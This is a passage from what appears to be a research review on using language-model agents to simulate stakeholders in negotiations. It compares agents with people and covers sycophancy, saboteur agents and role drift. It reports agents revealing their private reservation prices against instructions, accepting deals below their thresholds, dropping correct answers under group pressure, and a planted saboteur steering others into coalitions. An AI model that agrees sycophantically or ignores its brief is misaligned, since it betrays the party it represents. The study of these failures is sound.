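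The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of agents running GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote Bayesian agents, which are conventional programs that estimate the other players' values from the trades those players accept and refuse, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. To compare the groups, they calculated the largest total gain that a planner who knew everybody's values could achieve without making anyone worse off.

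In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of that maximum and GPT-4o agents 62%. Gemini agents achieved 42% to 45% across the versions of the game, and the Bayesian agents 74% to 80%. Judged by the totals alone, GPT-4o would be a good substitute for people.

People usually proposed trades that benefited themselves and exchanged roughly equal numbers of chips. The language models, by contrast, often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and their proposals gained them little or even left them worse off. Other agents accepted most of these offers, while people's proposals were refused more often.

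The total doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on the price. Suppose one player values blue chips at 20 cents, another values them at 90 cents, and both value green chips at 50 cents. Moving ten blue chips from the first player to the second creates $7 of value. If the second player pays ten green chips, the first gains $3 and the second $4. If the second pays only four, the first gains nothing and the second gains all $7. The total is $7 either way, but only one of these bargains resembles what people proposed. An organiser who reports only the joint score of a simulated deal likewise leaves out how the gains were divided.

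By accepting early, GPT-4o agents also often lost the chance to make better trades. In one example, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. The next proposal would have given the same player $2.00 for ten red chips, but the player had only one left. Accepting early would matter most in a negotiation where each step is binding.

The comparison has limits. The players couldn't talk, so it doesn't show how models argue. They were also anonymous strangers, whereas a farmers' representative may face the same ministry again next year. The models date from 2024, and two newer ones the team tried could not reliably propose valid trades. Agents played only with copies of themselves, so it is unknown how people would treat such generous partners, though Qian and colleagues suspect they would learn to demand more.

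### Few comparisons with several human parties

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared expert players with simulated ones in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The simulated and human players agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The simulation's aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers simulated the discussion among the players or asked the model directly for a team's decision. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly responded to each other.

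The simulation also failed to reflect the players' backgrounds and personal preferences. That is worrying for stakeholder agents, whose briefs may consist largely of background. But the wargame mainly tested which actions a team would choose, and did not have parties with opposed interests bargaining towards a deal that each could refuse.

Beyond these two, direct comparisons with three or more human parties are hard to find. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) had 243 people play three-person bargaining games, but it studied how they used AI advisers, coaches or delegates. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* had three parties and binding votes but no people. It cites earlier experiments on three-person bargaining, in which requiring unanimity could delay agreement and the procedure for making offers could change who benefited. Repeating those experiments with agents would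 be a fairly cheap way to add a comparison. The closest match to risk negotiation would give people and agents the same briefs and have them argue over several issues, which neither Qian's game nor the wargame did.

### The price of a house

There is more detail on how people and models concede in two-party negotiations. *LLM Rationalis* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used an existing set of human negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, so they had $10,000 to divide. Four small OpenAI models each played both sides in 100 negotiations.

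To measure timing, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *d* is the centre of the offers, *b* is half their range, *a* is the pace of the change and *c* determines when it happens. The researchers calculated a rigidity index from this curve, equal to 1 − 1.32/(|*a*| × number of turns). A value near 1 means a negotiator stood firm except for one short burst of concessions, while a value near 0 means the concessions came steadily. The table gives the results for negotiations in ordinary language.

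| | Median price | Buyer's share of the $10,000 | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 65% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-o4-mini | $226,300 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People split the difference, even when they could exchange only numbers. The models' prices favoured the buyer, in two cases by the whole $10,000. The human results appeared in 2023, so the models' training data may have included them, but any influence from them would have moved the price towards $230,000.

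One simple explanation is that three of the four models, when selling, often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A buyer who knows that price has no reason to pay more. An organiser can check for this by searching the transcripts for each party's threshold before interpreting any concessions.

The timing results are less solid because the negotiations lasted only five or six turns, which is very little data for a curve with four parameters on each side. The comparison of opening offers is even weaker, because the article describes its "anchor" both as the first offer and as the centre of all the offers. The median anchor was $230,500 for human buyers and $229,500 for human sellers. If those were opening offers, the buyers would typically have started above the sellers, so the figures are probably the fitted centres, which don't show how people or models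 opened.

Shah and colleagues also varied the strength of each side's position by changing its alternatives and time pressure. With background information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano agents reached a median price of $235,000 whether the seller or the buyer was in the strong position. GPT-4o-mini agents reached $225,000 in both cases. If stakeholder agents behaved like this, people using a simulation could wrongly conclude that a better alternative does nothing for the farmers. But the researchers tested only small models and report no human results for these versions of the negotiation.

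They also classified the negotiators' tactics. People's most common tactic was to listen and ask questions, which they used in 30% of cases. Every model used it in less than 5%.

### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent that asks few questions might still bargain well if it were told the other side's priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this with a buyer and a seller who negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, delivery, colour and warranty. Random weights determined how much each term mattered to each side. The researchers told only the buyer, only the seller, both or neither which terms the other side considered critical, important or flexible, and ran 100 negotiations for each of these four arrangements. Their main model was Qwen3-235B.

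Knowing the buyer's priorities did not help sellers. On a scale where 0 is walking away and 1 is a party's ideal contract, sellers averaged 0.45 when neither side was informed and 0.40 when they knew the buyer's priorities, while their uninformed buyers rose from 0.65 to 0.72. These averages seem to leave out failed negotiations, which made up 13% of the total when neither side was informed and 22% when the seller was. If each failure counts as 0, the seller's average still falls between the two conditions, from 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's stays at about 0.56.

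In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. At every turn, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far an agent's offer moved towards what it believed the other side wanted, and how far the same offer moved towards the agent's own top priorities. A good negotiator gives something in order to get something, so both figures should be positive on the same turn. When the agents made concessions, however, their own gain was usually close to zero or negative. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got practically no more money for it. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much price mattered to either side.

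The researchers then required agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This brought the deals no closer to the efficient ones. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. The rise may be chance, since two batches of the same uninformed set-up failed at rates of 13% and 5%.

*Vetoes and missed agreements* found a similar failure with the opposite result. In one of its games, the three parties would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if the vote failed. The second party publicly asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. Only the first party could choose the plan for the vote, and it proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second party vetoed. The first party could see all the points and knew it needed three votes. Another plan would have given it 57 points and left both other parties better off than no deal.

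Across 60 such games, the proposer got a plan that benefited everyone through the vote only six times. A proposer choosing at random would have put such a plan to the vote about half the time. When the display also showed how many parties would gain from each plan, the number passed rose to 31. Cosentino's sellers gave too much away and these proposers asked for too much, although both had the information they needed. Language models are therefore not always too cooperative, even when they haven't been told to be greedy.

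People also overreach and let first offers influence them, but neither experiment included people for comparison. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares models with human proposers in two simpler games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to share a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. In the dictator game, the other player can't refuse. A proposer who thinks strategically offers more when refusal is possible, but only five of the ten models did so. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the amount at stake.

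An organiser could quickly test the stakeholder agents in the sports-zone game by removing the ministry's veto and checking whether the company's proposals become less generous to the ministry. If they don't, the company's agent probably isn't taking the veto into account, and its compromises may come from a general tendency to make moderate offers.

### Winning deals and resembling people

*Skill* is the ability to get good deals, and *fidelity* is how closely an agent's behaviour matches that of the people it represents. In Qian's experiment, the Bayesian agents were the most successful players, and they succeeded by making one-sided demands that other players often refused. Making GPT-4o bargain more like them would have raised its earnings without improving its fidelity.

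*When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the study of bargaining in supply chains, is also mainly about skill. It compared nine models with perfectly rational bargainers. Before any penalty for delay, the strongest models captured 98.9% of the possible gains in 3.25 rounds, and the weakest captured 91.0% in 2.75 rounds. These scores don't measure how closely the models resemble people, who could differ from rational bargainers in other ways. The study had no human players, though it cites experiments in which people bargaining with private information usually agreed with little delay. It also cites Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found that agents were more inclined to agree than people were, with more efficient but possibly less equal results.

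In its tests of models negotiating with copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. But in the house negotiations, OpenAI's smaller models gave buyers between 65% and 100%. A model's bias towards one role can evidently change with the game, so an organiser can't measure it once and correct for it everywhere. Swapping the models that play the two sides in the actual scenario is a better check.

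The MIT negotiation competition clearly tested negotiating skill. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, it ran 182,812 negotiations between agents whose instructions came from 286 participants. With so many attempts, it provides good evidence of which instructions win. But the competition rewarded prompts for their results, whether or not any farmer or regulator would negotiate that way. *PieArena* (2026) had students negotiate against agents in a business course. In one exercise, the students and agents reached a deal in 92.1% of 89 completed sessions. This too measures how agents perform against people, and an agent could beat every student without negotiating the way students do.

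Bargaining skill matters when a company wants an agent to buy supplies, but an agent standing in for a group in a rehearsal needs to bargain as that group would. That includes making the group's mistakes and refusing to concede some points even when holding out gains it nothing. Higher scores in negotiation contests are therefore no evidence that a newer model is a better stand-in.

### Likeness to people outside bargaining

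Much larger studies have compared models with people in surveys and psychological experiments. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets to test how well 45 models predict the way a group's answers divide among the options. In simplified form, the score is

100 × (1 − distance of the prediction from people's answers / distance of equal shares from people's answers)

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction of equal shares scores 0. Suppose 70% of a group of farmers would accept a deal, 20% would accept it with conditions and 10% would refuse. A model that predicts 90%, 5% and 5% has a distance of 0.20, compared with 0.37 for equal shares, so it scores about 45.

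The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Stronger models have appeared since, but the errors are still informative. Models predicted stated opinions better than choices between actions, such as those in risky gambles and moral dilemmas. They also did worse at predicting particular groups, especially groups defined by how religious their members were, where the score fell by about ten points. Each question was asked on its own, without any interaction, so the benchmark can't show how a model would behave after ten rounds of argument.

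Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model gave to each participant's next action. Post-training made models worse at predicting these actions in nearly every comparison, and the decline grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. Still, newer versions of the assistants behind most stakeholder agents may be getting worse at predicting what people do.

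The two studies seem to contradict each other. Hu and colleagues gave the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 a score of 13 before post-training and 28 after it, but Binz and colleagues found that the same model before post-training was the most human-like of all those they tested. One likely reason is that they got answers from the models in different ways. Hu and colleagues had the post-trained models state percentages, such as 70% for one option and 30% for another, because this worked much better than using the probabilities of the models' own answers. Binz and colleagues measured the probabilities of the responses themselves. Post-training may therefore help a model describe people while making its own choices less like theirs.

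Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved predictions when most people agreed but made them worse when opinion was very divided, as it usually is in risk negotiations. An organiser who wants to know how growers' opinions are divided would probably do better to ask a model for an estimate than to create a hundred grower agents and count how many accept. However, a score of 40 suggests that even the estimate could be far off.

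Detailed personal descriptions may not help much either. Binz and colleagues added facts such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education, but this hardly changed the predictions of individual behaviour. They did not test briefs with interests, scores and red lines, which bear more directly on a negotiator's choices. It therefore seems wise for a brief to say more about what the farmer needs and can't accept than about the farmer's age and schooling.

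### Whether reasoning helps

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, reached a more encouraging result. In their task, a player can press four buttons that show red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Some buttons are blocked on each turn, and after two to 15 presses the player must say which button is biased. They compared models with 46 people who each completed 100 games.

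People found the right button about 61% of the time, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Longer reasoning made the models better at drawing conclusions from what they had seen, and they weighed the evidence more as people did. In one game, a model that reasoned only a little kept favouring the button that had looked best at first, although later presses pointed to another. With more reasoning, it favoured the other button. But longer reasoning did little to improve the models' choice of which button to press, and the best quarter of people remained clearly better at this. The gap resembles the one in the house negotiations, where people asked questions and models seldom did, though pressing buttons is a very different task from questioning a farmer.

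The button task result is compatible with Binz's finding that training for reasoning makes models less human-like. The button task has a right answer that people are trying to find, so a model that reasons better will also resemble skilled people more. Many of Binz's experiments instead record mistakes and habits that careful reasoning removes. Extra reasoning made little difference across the varied questions in SimBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 and o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0.

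Bargaining involves both calculation and cooperation. Reasoning should help an agent add up its scores correctly, but people also cooperate when it goes against their self-interest. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which people who had to decide quickly were more likely to cooperate than those with time to reflect. *Corrupted by reasoning* describes a game about contributing to a common fund, in which older kinds of model took advantage of others' contributions less than 1% of the time, while the figure for the reasoning model o1-mini reached 70%. Switching on extended reasoning to prevent arithmetic mistakes may therefore also change how willing the parties are to share a cost. Organisers should compare runs with and without it.

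Simulations may be better at showing the effect of such a change than at predicting how often each ending occurs. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated human experiments in operations management with the same number of simulated participants, and the simulations predicted the effects but missed the distributions. An organiser might cautiously use a simulation to test whether a veto helps the consumers, without trusting the percentage of runs in which they get their labels. *Diversity Without Fidelity* tests the endings themselves in simulated rulemaking.

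Training on human behaviour is another possible remedy. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a Llama model trained on data from psychological experiments, predicted people's behaviour better than the original model, even in new tasks. Centaur also beat the original in SimBench, but it scored only 8.5, against 16.6 for the ordinary post-trained version. It did keep more of the variety in people's answers. Neither study had Centaur negotiate, so it is unclear whether such a model could follow a private brief through an afternoon of bargaining.

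## Agreeing too readily: sycophancy and exploitation

An agent can bargain oddly and still give a negotiator useful practice, but not if it signs away what its party came to protect. The giveaway offers in Qian and colleagues' chip game and the unreciprocated concessions in Cosentino and colleagues' car sales suggest that this is a real danger. The usually suspected cause is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, against its instructions or the evidence.

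### Why training for approval might cause it

Developers post-train most assistants partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in assistants from several model families and traced it partly to such preferences. A sycophantic agent may concede early or accept another party's framing, even when this doesn't help its own side.

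Training rewards a model for agreeing with its user. The software often puts messages from other stakeholder agents in the part of the prompt where a user would normally write, so the model may well tend to agree with those agents too, even though they are not users.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Alibaba's models favoured buyers and OpenAI's favoured sellers. It treats this as an objection to the idea that post-training made all models accommodating in the same way, since the same side should then benefit whichever company built the model. The objection is probably weaker than it looks, because when both sides are eager to agree, eagerness alone doesn't predict which of them will give up more. Another result from the study fits the post-training explanation better. When the seller could wait and the buyer couldn't, rational bargaining would have left the buyer about 13% of the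 gains, but the simulated buyers got 40%. With the positions reversed, the buyers should have got 91% but got 71%. In both cases the stronger party gave away part of its advantage. People also like to split things evenly, though, so the models may have been imitating human fairness. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same negotiations with versions of one model that differ only in their post-training.

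### Telling a bad concession from a reasonable one

Negotiators have to concede, so counting concessions reveals little. A better test is whether a party accepts a deal worth less than its own threshold. In the flood barrier example, each party's threshold is 55 points. Farmers who settle for medium instead of large compensation drop from 85 points to 60, which is reasonable, but small compensation leaves them with 25, so they should refuse it. The *below-threshold acceptance rate* is the share of agreements in which at least one party accepted less than its threshold.

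Sarker and colleagues measured this rate in TASMAN, their voting game with five parties. In one scenario, a delivery company, a transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board negotiate over permits for kerbside freight hubs. Five issues with four options each give 1,024 possible deals. Four parties are honest, with minimum acceptable scores between 60 and 70 points out of 100 in the main set of games. The fifth secretly wants the talks to fail. Eight to ten deals in each game satisfy all four honest parties, and a deal needs four votes, so the honest parties can always pass one of these deals without the saboteur.

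The researchers ran 200 games with each model and reported one percentage for agreements and another for below-threshold agreements. They don't define what the second is a share of, but the figures show that it is a share of the agreements, not of all games. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5% of games, or 199 out of 200, and its below-threshold figure is 67.8%. That matches 135 out of 199, but no whole number of games out of 200. The other models' figures also fit a share of the agreements.

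| Model | Agreements in 200 games | Of these, below a party's threshold | Remaining agreements, as a share of all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 199 (99.5%) | 135 (67.8%) | 32% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 191 (95.5%) | 28 (14.7%) | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 189 (94.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 94% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 133 (66.5%) | 61 (45.9%) | 36% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 83 (41.5%) | 0 | 41.5% |
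| Gemini-2.5-Flash, reasoning | 94 (47.0%) | 0 | 47% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning has the highest agreement rate overall, but the lowest once bad deals are excluded. Its honest parties finished an average of 4.8 points above their thresholds, counting failed talks as zero. Gemini's parties finished 8.6 points above, even though more than half of their talks failed. Choosing a model by its agreement rate would therefore have meant choosing the one with the worst results for its parties.

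It is less clear that sycophancy caused the bad deals. In the same 200 games, the parties told to bargain hard voted against 58% of the proposals *above* their thresholds. Their instructions encouraged this, and the bad acceptances may have come mostly from the more accommodating parties. Still, a mainly sycophantic model would be unlikely to have rejected so many acceptable offers. The model may instead have been poor at judging what a deal was worth.

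*When LLM Agents Negotiate* supports that reading with its supply-chain negotiations. Agents were instructed not to accept a deal with an expected loss, but the weakest of three groups of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. Nearly all the cases came from two models without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini, at a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, at 20.0%. An agent can accept such a deal because it miscalculates, forgets to check the result against its limit, or knows the deal is bad and accepts anyway. Only the last is sycophancy in the strict sense. Miscalculation probably explains many of the cases, since buyers, who had to work out an expected profit under uncertain demand, accepted such deals 5.1% of the time, while sellers, who only had to cover a known cost, did so 1.4% of the time.

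The test also misses sycophancy above the threshold. A seller who includes the luxury interior without getting anything in return may still be far from the point where they would walk away. Detecting that requires a turn-by-turn comparison like the one Cosentino and colleagues made.

### Greedy parties and saboteurs

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* gave the first evidence that one party can influence the others in this kind of game. Abdelnabi's team changed the instructions for one or two parties in the sports-zone game and left the rest as willing to compromise as before. A greedy party had to maximise its own score but still wanted an agreement. A saboteur scored more if the talks failed, and the researchers suggested that it isolate one party by pushing deals which that party would oppose and others might support. They named the victim in one version and let the saboteur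 choose in the other.

| Variant | Feasible final deal (%) | All six parties satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone compromising | 81 | 33 |
| One greedy party that wants to restrict the project | 57 | 30 |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65 | 15 |
| Greedy company | 27 | 9 |
| Saboteur, free to choose a victim | 63 | – |
| Saboteur with a named victim | 58 | – |

A deal in the saboteur games had to satisfy all five of the other parties. With about 20 runs of each variant, only the drop to 27% is clearly too large to be due to chance. It is also the least surprising drop, because the company makes the final proposal and a greedy company proposes the deal it prefers.

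In some runs, the company's final proposal gave a party more when that party was greedy than when it was compromising, at the expense of other parties or the company itself. When the saboteur chose its own victim, it often made proposals so obviously against the majority that the other agents ignored them and repeated each other's more popular ideas. The saboteur did better when given a named victim, especially if its own preferences matched those of the company and the ministry. The three then formed a coalition, and the victim scored lower in the final deal.

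This is evidence of exploitation but provides little evidence about the effects of training, because the other agents' brief told them to compromise and the greedy party profits from that instruction. An organiser can still use the same experiment to learn about a real dispute. If making the hunters greedy changes the settlement a lot and making the farmers greedy doesn't, the procedure probably gives the hunters more power to influence the outcome.

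### Knowing whom to distrust and acting on it

Parties to a real dispute usually meet again, and they remember who blocked the last deal. In TASMAN, the same five parties play 20 different games in a row. They keep no transcripts between games, only a private trust score for each of the others, which ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. The saboteur has a cover story and a plausible set of preferences. According to its brief, a party that the others see as a constant blocker loses influence, and voting with the majority does it no harm when a deal will fail anyway.

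Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the scores after each game:

- **Beta reputation.** The agent counts good and bad conduct in the transcript, such as keeping a commitment or raising a new objection as soon as the others have met the old one. The software then calculates trust as (*P* + 1)/(*P* + *N* + 2), where *P* and *N* are the accumulated positive and negative evidence. Each game with any evidence adds one unit, split between *P* and *N*, and older evidence loses a tenth of its weight per game. Three good observations and one bad one in the first game give *P* = 0.75 and *N* = 0.25, which raises trust from 0.5 to 0.58.
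- **Rubric.** The agent calculates five measures of obstruction, for example how often a party's vote was decisive in sinking a deal and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. It chooses how to weight them. The new trust score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the result for the latest game.
- **Free-form.** The agent uses whatever criteria it likes, with the same 70/30 update.

The researchers focused on the reasoning versions of Gemini and Grok, which respected their thresholds and ended enough games without agreement to leave room for improvement. Honest agents easily identified the saboteur, scoring it lowest in at least 82.5% of their assessments by the fifth game of the main set. Of the three methods, the rubric worked best for Grok and free-form judgement worked best for Gemini, but each worked worst for the other model. Beta reputation came second for both and was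 the most dependable.

Under free-form judgement, Grok's hard bargainers trusted the saboteur more than its more accommodating parties did, with an average trust of 0.56 when they also had instructions on using trust, compared with 0.31. The private notes suggest that the hard bargainers took constant refusal as a sign of reliability. All six versions of the models also based most of their free-form judgement on consistency and willingness to compromise, and gave obstruction less than 5% of the weight, so a polite saboteur with a consistent story could score well.

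Agents' trust scores showed them who the saboteur was, but without advice on using the scores, agreement did not rise significantly with either model. The researchers then told agents that a tolerable deal from trusted parties is probably close to the best available, that the same offer from a distrusted party deserves suspicion, and that a party that always blocks should count as a lost vote, so a proposer needs to satisfy everyone else. The table shows Grok's agreement rates in a second set of games, with one hard bargainer instead of two.

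| Agreement rate, Grok (%) | Beta reputation | Rubric | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores without advice | 35.5 | 37.0 | 45.0 |
| The same scores, with advice | 66.0 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| Advice from the first game on | 68.5 | 58.0 | 68.5 |

Without trust scores, the agreement rate was 45.5%, so the largest gain was 23 points. Some of that may come from the advice alone, since agents with the same advice and random trust scores agreed in 55.5% of games. The middle row is the most informative because its agents received scores that earlier agents had formed without advice. Those scores already contained the useful information, but the earlier agents had failed to use it. Sarker and colleagues call this loss the *trust-agreement gap*, which they define as the difference between a model's agreement rate and the highest rate it could reach with the same trust scores under any instructions. Nobody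 can test every instruction, so experiments can only give a lower bound on the gap.

In many failed negotiations, an honest party proposed a deal that all four honest parties could accept, but a hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. In the main set of games, this happened in about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Cosentino's sellers similarly knew what the buyer wanted but gained nothing from knowing it.

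Here the parties held out too long, which is the opposite of sycophancy, and the saboteur profited from it. The advice made them agree more. This was an improvement, because trust never led an agent to accept an offer below its threshold, and the honest parties' average gain above their thresholds rose by 43% to 45% in the two best conditions. Gemini had the more accurate trust scores but gained less, at most 16 points, and it ignored or overrode those scores in most of its decisive rejections.

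An organiser should hesitate before copying the advice into a brief. Real farmers and campaigners may well let a good deal fail because they distrust one person at the table, so agents given the advice could make the talks look easier than they will be.

### Premature agreement in debates about facts

Much of the research on sycophancy between agents uses debates in which several models answer the same question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The questions have right answers, so researchers can see when an agent abandons a correct one.

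*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophancy between agents as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's assigned purpose. Its main measure, the *disagreement collapse rate*, is the share of debates that do not end with everybody correct, among those that begin with disagreement and at least one correct answer. For two copies of Llama 3.3 on common-sense questions, the rate was 86%. It fell to 49% with a third copy, and to 41% when a judge was added to the pair instead. The name is slightly misleading, because without a judge a debate that ends in continued disagreement also counts as a collapse.

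The team also had GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoed the others. Agents that echoed more also abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. The rating method explains part of this correlation, because GPT-5-mini was told to consider whether the agent changed its response to match the others, and an agent that abandons a correct answer has usually done so.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used better controls. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model through three rounds on hard mathematics and science questions. In one control, the agents revised their answers with the same prompt but without seeing other agents' answers. In the debates, up to 85.5% of agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round. Many of them may have reached that answer independently, because agents working alone on the same questions already agreed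 with each other about 82% of the time. Debate raised agreement to 90% and lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 60.7%. Across all three models tested, revising alone was at least as accurate as debating and used less than half the computation.

Some errors had causes other than conformity. Ministral agents gave up correct answers to mathematics questions 70% of the time after reading other agents' reasoning, yet they agreed with each other less than when they worked alone. The extra text seems to have confused them. Teams also lost correct answers when they voted. At least one member of Llama's teams had a correct answer for 69% of the science questions, but the teams chose it for only 45%.

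*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested debate in groups of three agents that mixed stronger and weaker models. Debate helped some groups and hurt others. The accuracy of one group, with one Llama and two Mistral agents, fell from 40% to 28% on a test of general knowledge. Agents that changed their answers moved from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and an agent was most likely to give up a correct answer when nobody else shared it. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers did not reduce the number of bad changes, and the paper concludes that sycophancy alone can't explain the failures. The prompt may have contributed by encouraging agents to change their answers, since it offered the other agents' solutions as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer.

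### From right answers to conflicting interests

These findings carry over to negotiation only in part, because following the majority is harder to excuse in a negotiation than in a quiz. It is sensible to doubt your answer to a sum when nine colleagues get a different one, but nine parties who want small compensation have given the farmers no evidence that it would cover their losses.

It may also be easier to prevent, because an agent in a scored game can check an offer against a minimum score, which an agent in a debate lacks. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Grok never signed a deal below that minimum. Most of the debating models were small or are now fairly old, so their exact rates are weak evidence about a current model with a clear threshold. The debate results are a better guide when the brief contains only ranked aims, because the agent then has to judge whether an offer is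 good enough. They apply most directly to factual disagreements within a negotiation, such as what a count of 100,000 bacteria per gram means for health. For example, the other agents could persuade a consumer agent to abandon its evidence even if it kept its demands.

The finding about isolated agents is especially relevant to three-party disputes. In the Bt and boar trial, the outnumbered party's objections changed both deals, but that party was in the position where debating agents most often gave in.

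### Signs in the transcript

Yao and colleagues list several signs of sycophancy: agreeing before any real discussion, copying other agents' phrases and reasoning, following whoever sounds most confident, and avoiding conflict. In a negotiation, each is weak evidence of sycophancy, because repeating the other side's words can be polite and everyone may quickly accept an obvious compromise. The signs are more worrying when an agent also concedes something and gets nothing in return, or when it justifies accepting a deal by how pleased the others will be and never mentions its own party's aims.

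When an agent accepts a deal below its threshold, its private notes can help to explain why. A wrong total suggests miscalculation, and a missing total suggests that the agent never checked. If the notes correctly put the deal at 25 points against a threshold of 55 and the agent still votes yes, sycophancy is a much better explanation. The notes may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so it also helps to repeat the vote several times, giving the agent the same brief and deal but not the other parties' messages. If the agent then refuses the deal, the conversation probably changed its vote. If it still accepts, pressure from the other parties was not the cause.

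### Reducing the fault

The easiest remedy is to have ordinary software compare every acceptance with the party's threshold, similar to the automated profit check that *When LLM Agents Negotiate* recommends for weaker models. During testing, the software should record bad acceptances without blocking them, because blocking them would hide how often the model makes the mistake. Calculating each deal's total for the agent is also sensible, because any remaining bad acceptances then can't come from faulty addition.

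In TASMAN, switching on reasoning cut bad deals from 67.8% to 14.7% of GPT-5.4-Mini's agreements and from 45.9% to none of Grok's. It also lowered Grok's overall agreement rate by 25 percentage points, so the organiser should check whether the parties are now rejecting good deals as well as bad ones.

Changing the brief is less predictable. An obvious start is to remove any sentence that tells everyone to compromise, but adding firm language can make agents too stubborn. TASMAN's hard bargainers, whose brief described them as unmoved by pressure, rejected between 47% and 81% of acceptable proposals when they had no trust scores, depending on the model. Yao and colleagues tried eight levels of agreeableness, from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Groups made up only of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the researchers recommend mixing the two types. The benefit was small. The best combination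 of two Qwen agents answered 83.9% of common-sense questions correctly, against 83.6% with no such instructions. In a stakeholder simulation, an agent's temperament should come from what the organiser knows about the party, even if a more combative agent would improve the debate.

The results of Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest another change that would be easy to make. Each agent could assess a proposal privately before reading the others' assessments, and then explain any change of position. The agents still have to talk to each other eventually, but the organiser would have a record of each agent's initial view. Simultaneous voting, as in TASMAN, similarly protects the decision itself, because no agent sees the others' votes before casting its own.

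Further training can make an agent much tougher. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer trained on the results of its negotiations and tested against sellers who begged, insulted it or refused to move. The study measured how much the buyer gained by bargaining. After training, its score rose from 0.15 to 0.70 against begging sellers, from 0.05 to 0.50 against insulting ones, and from zero to 0.13 against those who refused to move. But a buyer that ignores every plea would poorly represent a farmer who has known the seller for 20 years.

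The strictest solution takes the decision away from the language model. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), fixed rules calculate every price and the model only writes the messages. If a party's threshold were built into such rules, charm could not push the party below it, but the party also could not change its position in response to an argument, which was already the weakness of the older rule-based models.

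## Losing the role over a long negotiation

In *role drift*, an agent gradually loses its assigned identity or interests as the conversation grows longer. This differs from giving in to pressure, when the agent may still know which party it represents. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer's agent that was supposed to book a hotel room but partway through began to talk like the hotel. It proposed a package, and the hotel's agent accepted without correcting the mix-up. The state agency that turned against its own reservoir in the Longaví simulation may be another case.

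An agent can drift from its role in its tone, the identity it states or the interests it defends. A farmers' agent may become less blunt but still refuse low compensation. It may also call itself the farmers' representative until the last turn while voting for a deal that ruins them. Only a change in the interests it defends directly affects who wins, but most studies measure tone or stated identity.

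### From eight rounds to a hundred

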